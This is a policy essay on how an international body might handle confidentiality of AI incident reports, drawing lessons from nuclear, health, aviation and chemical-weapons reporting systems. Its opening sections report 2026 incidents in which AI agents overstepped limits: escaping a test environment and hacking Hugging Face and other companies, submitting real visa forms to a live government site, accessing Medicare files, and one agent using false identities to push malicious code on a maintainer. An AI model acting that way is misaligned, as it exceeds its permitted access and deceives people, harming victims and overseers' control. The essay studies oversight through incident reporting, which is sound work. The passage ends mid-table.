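# Confidentiality and public disclosure of AI incident reports held by an international body

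## What would an international body hold, and from whom would it be kept?

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. It records what the system did, which model was running, who was harmed and what the company changed afterwards. Governments have begun to discuss exchanging such reports across borders, as they already do for events at nuclear plants through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A body that collected them would have to decide who may read what. It could publish everything, keep everything confidential, or divide each report into a public summary, a member-only report for participating governments, and a restricted technical annex for named readers. The annex would hold details that are commercially sensitive or open to misuse.

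The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into other people's networks several times. In July, agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how companies still largely decide for themselves what to report, when and how. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public knows of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require developers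 to report.

### Incidents and near misses

Experts disagree about whether an event that caused no harm counts as an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, requires actual harm. This can be harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. The paper calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, an AI hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both harm events and near misses.

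*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that two reporting laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, mostly require developers to report incidents only once harm has occurred.

A body that exists to prevent repeat incidents would want a broader definition, under which an AI incident is any event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, so the two categories overlap. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case in which Anthropic asked a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a United States visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted that instead. The department received 20 such applications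 in May and August, all incomplete. It processed none and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The episode was an incident because the model acted outside its limits, and arguably also a near miss because no harm followed.

In July, AI agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Eurasia Review. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the rate does not apply to products on sale.

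Near misses matter for confidentiality because they are easy to hide. A power cut or a stolen database has victims who will complain, but when an AI agent departs from its task during a private test and causes no harm, often only the tester knows. An international body would hear of it only if the tester chose to report it.

### Who knows, and in what order

Information about an incident usually starts with the developer (the company or laboratory that built the model) and then reaches the affected organisation, whose systems, staff or customers were involved. One or both of them inform a national authority, such as a regulator or a cybersecurity agency. In an international arrangement, the national contact point (the office that sends reports abroad and controls who at home may read those that come in) would forward the report to the secretariat, the body's permanent staff, who would store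 it and distribute it to other states. The public, which includes safety researchers and journalists but also rival companies and attackers, is usually the last to receive the information.

An Australian case shows how slow even the early steps of reporting can be. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on the government's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data that followed the Hugging Face attack, and notified the Australian government on 10 September by e-mailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. There was no international secretariat to pass the report on.

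If an international body had existed, either Australia, which ran the portal, or the United States, where OpenAI is based, could have acted as the reporting state, the one that sends the report. Australia might have wanted to hide the weakness of a government website and the United States to protect an American company, so they could well have asked the secretariat to restrict different passages of the same report.

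Reports can also come from users. Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, has argued that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models (the most capable ones) comes from developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also run into serious failures and near misses (CNA, *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*). A user's report would contain less about the cause than a developer's, and might name a developer that had no say in what the user wrote.

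### What a full report contains

The closest thing to an international template is a list of 29 fields that Perset, Aranda and Rispal drew up for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). They started with 88 candidate fields from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor, and the AI Incident Database, which a non-governmental group runs. They kept 10 fields that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that filled gaps.

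Seven of the framework's 29 fields are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and version, the developer, and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. None of the fields is for recording who may read the others. Perset and colleagues intend the framework to help jurisdictions share information "without prejudice to privacy, intellectual property, or security laws", which leaves confidentiality to each country.

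Engineers who want to prevent a repeat need more than the mandatory minimum. Eurasia Review's list for AI agents covers the agent's original assignment and available tools, what it did beyond that assignment, the evidence, how the incident was detected and contained, the effects on third parties, and the conditions under which work resumed. Adding the OECD's fields gives roughly the following report. The right-hand column is inferred from what each field contains, and no international AI rule yet sets it.

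| Field | Typical content | Whom release could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | When the event began, when the developer noticed, when it told anyone | The developer and the reporting state, if the dates show a late warning |
| Model and version | Product, release, safeguards on or off | The developer; everyone, while that version still has the fault |
| What happened | The task, the agent's tools, each step beyond the task | The victim, whose defences the account describes; the developer's reputation |
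| Harm | Injury, financial loss, exposed data, stopped services | The victim; the reporting state, if the harm fell on a ministry or a power grid |
| Cause | Training fault, missing safeguard, human error | The developer, through lawsuits, fines and lost trade secrets; everyone, if other models share the fault |
| Logs | Commands, network records, model output | The victim, through passwords and personal data; the developer; everyone, if the logs contain a working attack |
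| Fix | Patch, new safeguard, changed test set-up | Hardly anyone once it is in place; everyone, if it shows attackers what to work around |
| Names | Staff, developer, affected organisation, the person who reported | The people and organisations concerned, above all an employee who reported |

The conflict between disclosure and confidentiality is greatest over the cause of an incident and the logs. Another developer can look for the same fault in its own model only if it knows the cause. An outside investigator needs the logs to check the developer's account, because an agent's fluent explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence. But the logs may contain attack code and a victim's data.

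Fields that look harmless on their own can reveal which incident a report describes when combined. A date, a country and the words "health statistics portal" would identify the Australian breach even if every name were removed.

Existing public databases hold little sensitive information, so they mostly avoid the problem of confidentiality. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another open collection, and found only six fields in common: an identifier, a title, a description, the date, the deployer and the developer. Neither database had enough detail on cause, context and impact for a thorough analysis.

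### Four kinds of protection

People use "confidential" for four protections, each of which addresses a different fear. Suppose an AI agent has entered a hospital's network through a flaw in widely used software that the vendor has not yet fixed.

- Limiting who may read the report keeps the flaw from attackers, provided that no reader leaks it. Originator control, the rule that whoever supplied information must agree before anyone passes it on, is a strict form of this.
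- Removing names, or de-identification, spares the hospital and the developer embarrassment. A nameless report can still tell an attacker how to get in.
- A use limit restricts what readers may do with what they read. A regulator might study the report but have no right to fine the developer on the strength of it.
- Delaying publication holds the text back until the vendor has repaired the flaw. After that everyone can read it, names included.

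A body that picks the wrong tool gives up openness without gaining anything in return. If a developer fears a fine, restricting who can read its report doesn't help when the regulator is one of the readers. The developer needs a limit on how the regulator can use the report. If a developer fears headlines, that limit does nothing, but secrecy or de-identification might help. Wei and Heim, who examined nine safety-critical industries in the United States, observe that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A voluntary channel to a regulator would fail if the prospect of fines kept people from using it.

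Reports can also be de-identified to different degrees. Wei and Heim distinguish open, confidential and anonymous reporting by who has access to the reporter's identity. In a confidential system, the receiving body normally knows who reported and keeps the name to itself, so it can ask the reporter follow-up questions, which is not possible in a fully anonymous system.

Some of these tools are already used piecemeal. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer told reporters that the company lets organisations affected by the incidents it uncovers in its review decide whether to be named, and otherwise gives a general account of what it found and did, according to The Straits Times. Agarwal and Nene note that AIAAIC withholds its contributors' details from everyone and reserves its data on harm for premium members.

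Delayed publication is also easy to confuse with delayed reporting. A body can withhold a report from the public for a year and still warn the victim within hours. In the Australian case, OpenAI was slow to tell the government that had to secure the portal, and no argument for confidentiality supports that delay.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, an international collection already in operation, gathers incidents and hazards from reputable news outlets in real time, so everything in it is already public. The OECD acknowledges that public reporting captures only part of what occurs. In 2025, Perset and colleagues planned to open the monitor to outside submissions, which would test the 29-field framework and add events the press had missed. In February 2026, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said coordinated transparency and incident reporting were among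 the most critical safety infrastructure to develop, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

As of the start of December 2026, no international body pools confidential AI incident reports among governments, despite proposals that autumn. The EU's AI Office receives reports from developers under the AI Act, and OpenAI notified it of the Hugging Face attack. But the Office acts as a regulator. Fischer and Presta report that it judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. National reporting laws likewise send information to a domestic authority.

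Wong made the most specific proposal on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. He suggested a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then explore how to exchange it securely. He said the exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway, the hosts, announced expert-level talks but gave no timetable, and did not say in their statement that the pilot would go ahead. The meeting followed a call in September by more than 20 leaders for measures including shared reporting of serious safety incidents. The leaders of the United States and China did not sign it, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence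 Wong*.

Those two countries agreed in September on their own channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, leading companies in both countries do not currently give their governments the information the channel would need. The French presidency announced a further appeal on 9 November, which supports better incident reporting and a public directory of non-sensitive model evaluation results. It too lacks a timetable, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

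An international body that keeps incident reports secret may receive more of them, and fuller ones, from companies and states that would otherwise stay silent. But fewer people will be able to learn from those reports or check whether they are true.

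## How does the nuclear reporting system restrict access, and what has it achieved?

The nuclear industry has faced that trade-off since the early 1980s. Governments exchange closed reports about their power plants through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a semi-autonomous part of the OECD, began work on it in 1978. In 1983 the IAEA extended the system to all its member states with a nuclear power programme, and the two agencies have run it together since.

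The IRS is a useful precedent for AI because governments submit technically detailed reports that the public cannot read. Even states that are hostile to each other take part. NEA (2020) lists India and Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine, and the United States, China and Iran as participants.

### From the plant to the password-holder

IAEA (2010) gives an example of what countries report. During a periodic test, one of a unit's four emergency diesel generators did not start because a rubber part in a starter motor was defective. These generators power a plant's safety equipment when the normal electricity supply fails. An inspection after the test found similar defects in five of the eight starter motors. The regular maintenance programme had not covered the part. No harm followed, but in a real power cut the unit might have had fewer working generators than planned, and other plants could well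 have the same motors.

A report on such a fault starts with the company that runs the plant, which is usually required to tell its national regulator about hazards. The national coordinator, the nuclear equivalent of a national contact point, then judges whether the event is of international interest. This step is voluntary. The secretariat may ask a country about an incident it has heard of elsewhere, but it cannot demand a report.

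The reporting system is voluntary, but Article 19 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges its parties to take steps to share important operating experience through existing channels. The article does not specify which events count as important.

Coordinators have some guidance on which events are significant for safety. The IAEA counts an event as significant if it seriously weakened a plant's layers of protection, taught lessons that could prevent something worse elsewhere, or resembled an earlier event but taught something new. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant* (2025), which reprints the early-1980s text that set out the NEA's system, includes an older and longer list. That list runs from radioactive releases to near misses, and includes events that attract great public interest if they bear directly on plant safety. Because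 it covers near misses, it is broader than the AI laws in Europe and California.

The OECD guidelines also set deadlines. A short report should arrive within one month of the event or its discovery, and a detailed one normally within three months. The secretariat should forward each report to the participants within three working days.

Since 1995 the IAEA has handled the reports and checked their quality. It adds each one to a searchable online database and e-mails users when a new report appears. A full report describes the event, its causes and consequences, the corrective action and the lessons, often with photographs and diagrams. A participant that wants to know more asks through the secretariat, which sends the answer to all participants, so no country gains an advantage by asking.

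Users receive passwords according to their need to know, and each country designates its own authorised users. The IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* lists the intended readers as regulators, utilities, technical support organisations, vendor companies, research establishments and technical universities. The restriction therefore keeps out journalists and the general public, but not necessarily commercial rivals.

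The reports also identify whom they are about. The OECD's form has fields for the country, plant, unit number, licensee (the company that holds the operating licence) and reactor manufacturer. A vendor with a password could read about faults in a competitor's reactor. Copying this arrangement would do little to reassure AI developers who worry mainly about trade secrets.

### "Restricted" and "Confidential"

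Of the two classes of report in the OECD guidelines, "restricted" is the default. It is also the OECD's routine marking for its documents, so it is not especially strict. The competent authority in each member country that receives a restricted report decides who else in that country may see it, as long as the use is for "official purposes". The country that sent the report has no further say. With 37 participants, the IAEA's figure for 2022, 36 foreign authorities would each decide who may read a given report.

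The phrase "official purposes" limits how reports can be used, but only loosely. It would clearly allow a regulator that read about the starter motors to order an inspection of its own plants. The guidelines do not define the phrase or ban using a report to punish anyone.

That gap probably matters less for nuclear power than it would for AI. Most of the authorities that read a report about a French plant have no power over that plant and can't fine its operator. An AI developer sells the same model in many countries, so nearly every authority that reads about a fault in the model may also be able to penalise the company. If the only restriction were that reports be used for "official purposes", the developer would be exposed to penalties from all of them.

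The "Confidential" class is stricter. If the reporting country requests it, the report goes only to the organisations and people on a list of recipients, and nobody may pass it on without that country's prior authorisation. This is a limited form of originator control. The same list applies to all confidential reports, so a country does not choose the recipients for each event. Only the country can request the stricter class, so a plant operator who wants it has to persuade its own government.

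The guidelines do not make reports in either class public automatically, for example after a fixed number of years or once repairs are complete. A report from 1985 about a part that no plant still uses would stay restricted unless somebody decided to release it.

Countries without nuclear plants can join as observers and receive the reports if they agree to take on the reporting commitment should they ever have a reactor. These terms are generous, since a country may receive reports for decades without ever having one to send. The arrangement would need adjusting for AI. Most countries have no developer of frontier models, but they can still have incidents, as Australia found. States that only use AI systems could therefore report from the first day.

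These access rules date from the system's founding, and the agencies have revised their working guidelines several times since. Joint guidelines appeared in IAEA (1998) and then in IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2010), which the 2022 edition replaced. The NEA's 2020 account of the system describes restricted access and need-to-know passwords but does not mention a "Confidential" class, so countries may no longer use that class much. For anyone drafting rules for an AI body, the 2022 edition is the better source of current wording, and the two classes are better treated as a historical model.

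### What the public gets instead

The agencies say they keep the reports closed because the reports are useful mainly to technical experts and because the restriction "encourages openness within the nuclear community", including about the details of incidents and how the plants responded. The first reason is weak, because publishing a report that only experts can follow does no obvious harm. The second is the one that matters for AI. The same sentence appears in the IAEA's 2010 book and the NEA's 2020 book, and neither book gives evidence for it.

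Those books are the main thing the public receives. The agencies call them Blue Books and published seven between 2000 and 2020, covering events from 1996 to 2017. For the seventh, consultants met in Vienna in July 2018 and sorted 246 reports into three categories: human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. The text was drafted at a second meeting in October. It summarizes six of the 246 events individually and uses the rest for general lessons. One such lesson is that experienced maintenance workers often make up for small errors in an old procedure, while newer colleagues follow it as written.

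A lesson like that is useful to a plant manager and embarrasses nobody, but it is published late. The Blue Book on 2012–2014, for which NEA reviewed 258 reports, came out in 2018, and the one on 2015–2017 came out in 2020. An outsider who relied on these books would have learned about an event between two and six years after it happened.

The Blue Books do not compare countries, reactor types or operating practices. The NEA explains that the system exists to share lessons, and that the number of reports does not indicate how safely a country runs its plants. The lack of comparisons removes one reason for a coordinator to withhold reports, since a country that reports a lot cannot end up at the bottom of a published ranking. It also means citizens cannot see whether their own government reports anything.

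The books leave out most names, though not always successfully. The 2010 edition describes maintenance work in an unnamed plant's switchyard, where the plant connects to the power grid. The workers did not follow procedures, and nobody had told the plant's operators about the work. A short circuit followed and, because of another maintenance error inside the plant, the voltage surge reached the backup power supply. Two of the supply's four independent parts, with their diesel generators, were unavailable for about twenty minutes, and the control room lost some indicators. The reactor shut down automatically and its cooling continued. The account does not name the country, but a nearby caption about a switchyard short circuit credits the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority.

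The same case is also the best evidence in the book that sharing works. According to the caption, many plants worldwide went on to analyse how their own backup supplies would behave. The previous Blue Book had already discussed the danger of grid disturbances, but the event happened shortly after its publication. That general warning had not been enough, and plants acted once they had a specific failure to study, which suggests that general lessons cannot replace detailed reports.

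A second public channel, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), is much faster. The two agencies introduced it in 1990, and it rates the seriousness of an event from 1 to 7 so that the media and the public can understand it. The IAEA expects safety-significant events at level 2 and above to be in the IRS as well, so anyone who sees such a rating for a power plant can infer that a fuller, closed report probably exists.

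National authorities write the entries on the public INES website, which the IAEA hosts, and remain responsible for them. On 1 April 2026, the day it received the news, Iran's nuclear regulator posted a report of missile and air strikes on a steel factory that uses sealed radioactive sources (IAEA, 2026). The entry attributes the strikes to Israel and the United States. Public summaries of AI incidents could easily carry similar accusations if each government wrote its own, for instance after an AI agent built in one country hacked a ministry in another. A secretariat would have to decide whether to edit such text or, like the IAEA, leave responsibility with the government that wrote it.

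### Do the numbers support the official reason?

If closed access makes countries willing to report, the effect might be visible in the number of reports they submit. The NEA has published yearly counts for 1981 to 2018, which add up to 4,310 reports. The totals and averages below are calculated from these counts.

| Years | Reports | Average per year | Lowest and highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
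| 1981–1990 | 1,692 | 169 | 97 (1981) and 231 (1985) |
| 1991–2000 | 1,180 | 118 | 76 (2000) and 177 (1992) |
| 2001–2010 | 774 | 77 | 63 (2002) and 90 (2008) |
| 2011–2018 | 664 | 83 | 77 (2018) and 98 (2014) |

The number of reports fell by more than half between the 1980s and the 2000s, then settled at around 80 a year. Membership grew from 31 countries in the 2010 book to 35 in the 2020 book. The 77 reports in 2018 come to about two per country, which is not many for a system whose confidentiality is meant to encourage openness.

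Still, the fall in reports doesn't refute the official reason for restricting access. The agencies restricted access throughout the period, so there are no years of open access to compare with. If the public could have read the reports, countries might have sent ten a year, or the same eighty. Without a comparison, the 4,310 reports don't prove that secrecy worked either. They show that countries will report under restricted access, but not that they report because of it.

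The decline has several possible explanations. Plants may have had fewer serious events. Coordinators may have become more selective, and the NEA does stress that the database contains "high quality reports". Governments may have given the work less staff time or become less candid. The decline could therefore reflect an improvement, such as fewer serious events, or a problem, such as less candour. The NEA warns against reading a change in the number of reports as a change in safety.

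One outside source, GlobalSpec's textbook extract *Nuclear Safety*, says that countries' contributions are often out of proportion to the number of plants they operate, and attributes this to "local organization problems". If this is right, a country that sends few reports may lack people to write them, and stricter confidentiality would not help. The extract gives no figures, so its explanation is only an informed opinion.

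A better test would measure the share of reportable events that reach the database. Someone with a password could check whether the IRS holds a report on every power plant event publicly listed at INES level 2 or above. If many were missing, restricted access would not have been enough to secure even the reports that the IAEA expects. An AI body could run a similar check from the start by comparing its members' reports with the incidents that the press and affected organisations reveal.

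The figures available after 2018 cover participation, not the number of reports. The IAEA counted 37 countries in the system in 2022. Representatives of 23 countries attended the meetings near Paris in September and October 2025, gave more than 20 presentations on recent events and discussed an upgrade of the database, according to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems*. The system is evidently still in use, but it is unclear whether countries now report more or less than they did in 2018.

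### Have plants learned from the reports?

The number of reports matters less than whether they prevent accidents. The 2010 Blue Book reported no reactor accidents anywhere from 2005 to 2008, the period it covered, and partly credited the sharing of operating experience, including through the IRS. Four years without an accident is weak evidence that this sharing prevents them. The accident at Fukushima Daiichi happened nine months after the book came out in June 2010.

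Both books also report that similar events recur. Most events that countries reported in 2005–2008 had causes the industry already knew. In 2015–2017 countries again reported events similar to those of earlier years, and the NEA concluded from this that plants had not always carried out corrective action effectively. Reports involving human performance stayed at roughly 50 a year from 2008 to 2017.

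Nobody can count the failures that well-informed engineers prevented, so repeat events do not show that the IRS is useless. They do suggest that receiving a report is easier than acting on it, which requires checking whether domestic plants have the same fault, finding the money to fix it and training staff. The Blue Books do not examine whether closed access makes this harder, but it may, because journalists, independent engineers and local residents can't ask why a plant ignored a warning they have never seen.

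The 2010 book also describes a case of concealment. At a plant shut down for inspection, workers who were not following the procedures operated some valves, and three control rods, which absorb neutrons to stop the chain reaction, moved partly out. The chain reaction started again. The protection system stopped the rods from moving out further but did not automatically put them back. The plant did not report the event to its national authority for several years, and somebody falsified the data.

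Similar events had already occurred at other plants, which had not told the rest of the industry. The IAEA believes the event might have been avoided if they had. No confidentiality rule at the IAEA could have helped, because the information never left the plants. Confidentiality rules at an international body would likewise not help with near misses in private AI tests, unless the developer has a reason or duty to tell its own government first.

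### If the United States publishes its reports, why restrict them?

The United States, a large member of the IRS, is far more open at home than the system requires. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets anyone search licensee event reports, in which the companies that run the plants describe events. NRC's *Reports Associated with Events* also offers inspection reports and event notifications, and describes the whole collection as "in the public domain". NRC's *Event Notification Reports* run from 1999 into 2026 and include downloadable raw data.

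American operators have kept filing reports for decades knowing that the public will be able to read them, which is a serious problem for the claim that incident reporting depends on secrecy. However, they report to a regulator that can require them to do so. The American record therefore shows that people can keep reporting when their reports are made public, provided they have a legal duty to report. It is much weaker evidence about a coordinator who can choose whether to send a report abroad.

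Restricting the international copy of a report protects very little when the NRC has already published the event. It may protect extra detail about causes, if the international report contains more than the domestic one. The restriction mostly helps members whose own laws or habits keep such reports confidential. The OECD guidelines restrict what recipients do with a report but do not forbid a country to publish information about its own plants, so a government that publishes this information can share a database with one that publishes nothing.

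An AI body could adopt the same rule without breaching anyone's confidentiality. If a reporting state has lawfully published an account of an incident, the secretariat could release that account too. Researchers would at least not have to search dozens of national websites.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited because a description of a defective rubber part gives an attacker little to work with, unlike the logs of an AI agent's break-in. The IRS's reporting criteria cover plant safety, meaning breakdowns, human error, and outside events such as floods or aircraft crashes. Security is largely separate, and the IAEA safety guide *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* leaves out security experience mainly because it is confidential. Many of the AI incidents of 2026 were intrusions into computer networks, which would count as security matters, so the IRS offers little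 guidance on how to share reports of them.

### The operators' own exchange

Nuclear companies also share experience without going through governments. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) runs a private service that gives its members information on events. GlobalSpec's extract places WANO alongside the IRS as a source and praises the operators for sharing what they know.

According to the NEA, plant operators typically have access to several sources, including the IRS and the exchanges that operators run themselves, while regulators have access to fewer. Regulators therefore cannot count on seeing the reports that utilities share with each other, even though utilities may read those that governments share. WANO does have some connection to the public side of the field, as it co-sponsors the INES website.

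Companies might well be franker with their peers, because other members can't fine them and all of them suffer if an accident at one plant turns the public against nuclear power. But the exchange is private, so outsiders have no good way to check whether its reports are more numerous or more honest than those in the IRS.

AI developers could set up something similar, and it might work faster than reporting through national governments for faults that several models share. Competition would be a larger obstacle than in the nuclear industry, since AI companies sell rival products to the same customers worldwide. A developers' group also would not have warned the Australian government about its Medicare portal.

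## What rules do health, aviation, chemical weapons and cybersecurity bodies use?

The IRS lets governments make nearly every decision about access. Bodies in other fields have more detailed rules, and one of them, the World Health Organization (WHO), can pass on a government's information even if that government objects.

### Health: WHO can share without permission

Governments report disease outbreaks and other health threats to WHO under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement from 2005 that they amended in 2024. The amended text took effect in September 2025 and applies to 182 of 196 states, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The United States is among the states that rejected it.

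Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, as amended and reproduced by the Council of the EU, gives a state 24 hours after assessing an event to notify WHO if the event may be a public health emergency of international concern. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. States must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. Gomez and colleagues use this requirement as a model for AI incidents that developers should escalate before anyone has confirmed harm.

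States must also inform WHO within 24 hours when they have evidence of a risk outside their own territory, such as an infected traveller or contaminated goods arriving from abroad, according to a presentation by WHO's regional office for the Americas, PAHO (2023). Under an equivalent AI rule, a country harmed by a foreign model would have to report the incident even if the developer's own government preferred not to.

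WHO's rules have no levels of secrecy. What the secretariat may do with information depends on how it arrived. Suppose a government notifies WHO of an unexplained cluster of deaths. Article 11 allows WHO to use the notification to verify the event, assess it and offer help. WHO may not make it generally available to other states unless the notifying state agrees or one of these conditions holds:

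- WHO's Director-General has declared an emergency of international concern.
- WHO has confirmed evidence that the infection or contamination has spread internationally.
- Control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- Travel or trade that may be carrying the infection calls for immediate international controls.

WHO must consult the affected state before sharing information, but the state cannot veto disclosure. The Director-General can also declare an emergency over the state's objections, after hearing from the state and an expert committee. The 2024 amendments kept this basic design and added a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency.

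Even if a state does not report an event, WHO may act on press reports and other unofficial sources. A state that WHO asks about such a report must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the state then declines WHO's offer to work together, WHO can share what it knows with other governments when the risk is serious enough. The IRS secretariat has no comparable power.

WHO releases information to governments mainly through the Event Information Site, which WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* describes as a password-protected platform for the focal points, the offices in each country that communicate with WHO. PAHO notes that the focal points receive this information in confidence. They also have to pass information on to the relevant parts of their own administration, which include border posts, clinics and hospitals under the amended text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments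 to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Sharing this widely makes sense in an outbreak, when a nurse may need to recognise the symptoms, but it would be reckless to circulate the details of a working computer attack in the same way.

Staff turnover makes it harder to control who has access. According to WHO, about a fifth of the people primarily responsible for the focal points change every year. An AI body with a similar network would constantly have to cancel old passwords, and a person who moved from a ministry to an AI company would take what they had learned with them.

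WHO reports individual events to the public in Disease Outbreak News. According to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News (DONs)*, it can publish a state's information there only if other information about the same event is already public and an authoritative and independent account is needed. The reports therefore mostly confirm, correct and add to what people have heard. WHO acknowledges that they do not cover every event it is responding to. The Director-General must, however, announce any declared emergency and publish the accompanying recommendations.

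Under this rule, the incidents an AI secretariat could discuss would depend largely on press coverage. It could have published its own account of the Hugging Face attack once the attack was in the news. It could not have published anything about a near miss in a private test unless the reporting state agreed or somebody leaked it.

WHO's test for sharing with governments fits AI badly for another reason. An outbreak usually starts in one place, so crossing a border is a meaningful sign that it has got worse. A fault in a commercial model is present from the first day in every country where the model is sold. Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested their own criteria on psychological harm from chatbots. The harm was continuous and worldwide, so it always met the cross-border criteria, and they could not show when it got worse. If "international spread" ended confidentiality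 for AI reports, hardly any report on a widely sold model would ever be confidential.

### Aviation: the findings are public, the recordings are not

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets its rules on accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashed normally investigates. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where the airline is based, may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. The representatives and advisers see much of the evidence during the investigation, but they may not reveal its progress or findings without the investigating country's consent.

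ICAO's Annex 13 specifies in advance which types of record the investigating state must publish and which it must protect. ICAO does not classify any of the material itself.

The state investigating an air accident must publish the final report as soon as possible, and within twelve months if it can. If it needs longer, it must issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Before publication, it sends a draft to the other states involved, which normally have 60 days to comment. It must then either change the text or, if those states wish, append their comments. Neither the airline nor the manufacturer can veto publication.

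The protected list includes cockpit voice recordings and their transcripts, witness statements, medical details, air traffic control recordings, and the investigators' working analyses. The state may release these for purposes other than the investigation only if an authority it has designated, often a court, decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations. The final report may include the parts relevant to the analysis but should not name the people involved. The state must also take steps to keep all the audio from the public.

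In aviation, anyone can read the full explanation of why an aircraft crashed, but the raw material behind it stays closed, mainly so that crews speak freely in the cockpit and witnesses speak freely to investigators. The IRS, by contrast, keeps the whole report closed and releases only general lessons.

Annex 13 also bars investigators from apportioning blame, since the sole purpose of the investigation is prevention. Gomez and colleagues cite the annex as a precedent for investigating near misses without assigning blame. But lawyers and journalists can still read a public report about a badly designed sensor and decide for themselves who was at fault.

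Annex 19, on safety management, covers the much larger number of reports that pilots, mechanics and airlines file when there has been no crash. It directs states to protect data from voluntary reporting, and recommends the same for compulsory reporting. Authorities may not disclose this data to the public or use it in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees or organisations. They may still use it for safety measures, so a regulator that learns of a cracked part can order airlines to replace it.

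Exceptions cover apparent gross negligence, wilful misconduct and crime. A competent authority may also release data when this is necessary for justice or safety and the benefit outweighs the harm to future reporting. It should then leave out personal details and prefer summaries where they are enough. This is one reason de-identification is common in aviation.

This is the clearest use limit in any of these systems, and it is much more precise than "official purposes" in the nuclear guidelines. An AI developer that fears fines in dozens of countries could reasonably ask for something like it. It is less clear that the developer could rely on the promise, because each state applies the annex through its own laws, and a state that does not comply with a standard can notify ICAO of the difference and continue not to comply.

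Accident reports can also be published late and disputed. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, well past the twelve-month target. The United States, where Boeing built the aircraft, disagreed with parts of the report. Its National Transportation Safety Board published its comments separately and complained that Ethiopia had not appended them to the report. AI incidents would produce similar disputes between a government representing the victims and the government of the country that makes the product.

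After an air crash, the wreckage and flight recorders are usually in the country that investigates. In the Medicare case, Australia might have qualified as the investigating state, but it would have depended on OpenAI, an American company, for the most important records.

The protection for cockpit recordings would not fit AI incidents neatly either. Pilots might talk less if they expected the recordings to be made public, but an AI agent's log of commands raises no such concern. A developer may have other good reasons to withhold the log, such as that it contains the victim's passwords or shows an attack that still works, but those reasons can lapse once the passwords are changed and the flaw is fixed. Messages between the developer's engineers are more comparable to cockpit recordings.

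### Chemical weapons: secrecy in return for inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the strictest confidentiality rules. Its inspectors enter chemical plants and military sites to check that nobody is making chemical weapons, and they inevitably see trade and defence secrets. States accept the inspections partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention protects what inspectors learn.

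OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, makes information confidential in either of two ways. The state that supplied it and to which it refers can designate it as such. Failing that, the Director-General can decide that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the state or the working of the treaty. A longer policy, OPCW (2017), then divides confidential information into three levels:

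| Level | Expected result of a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
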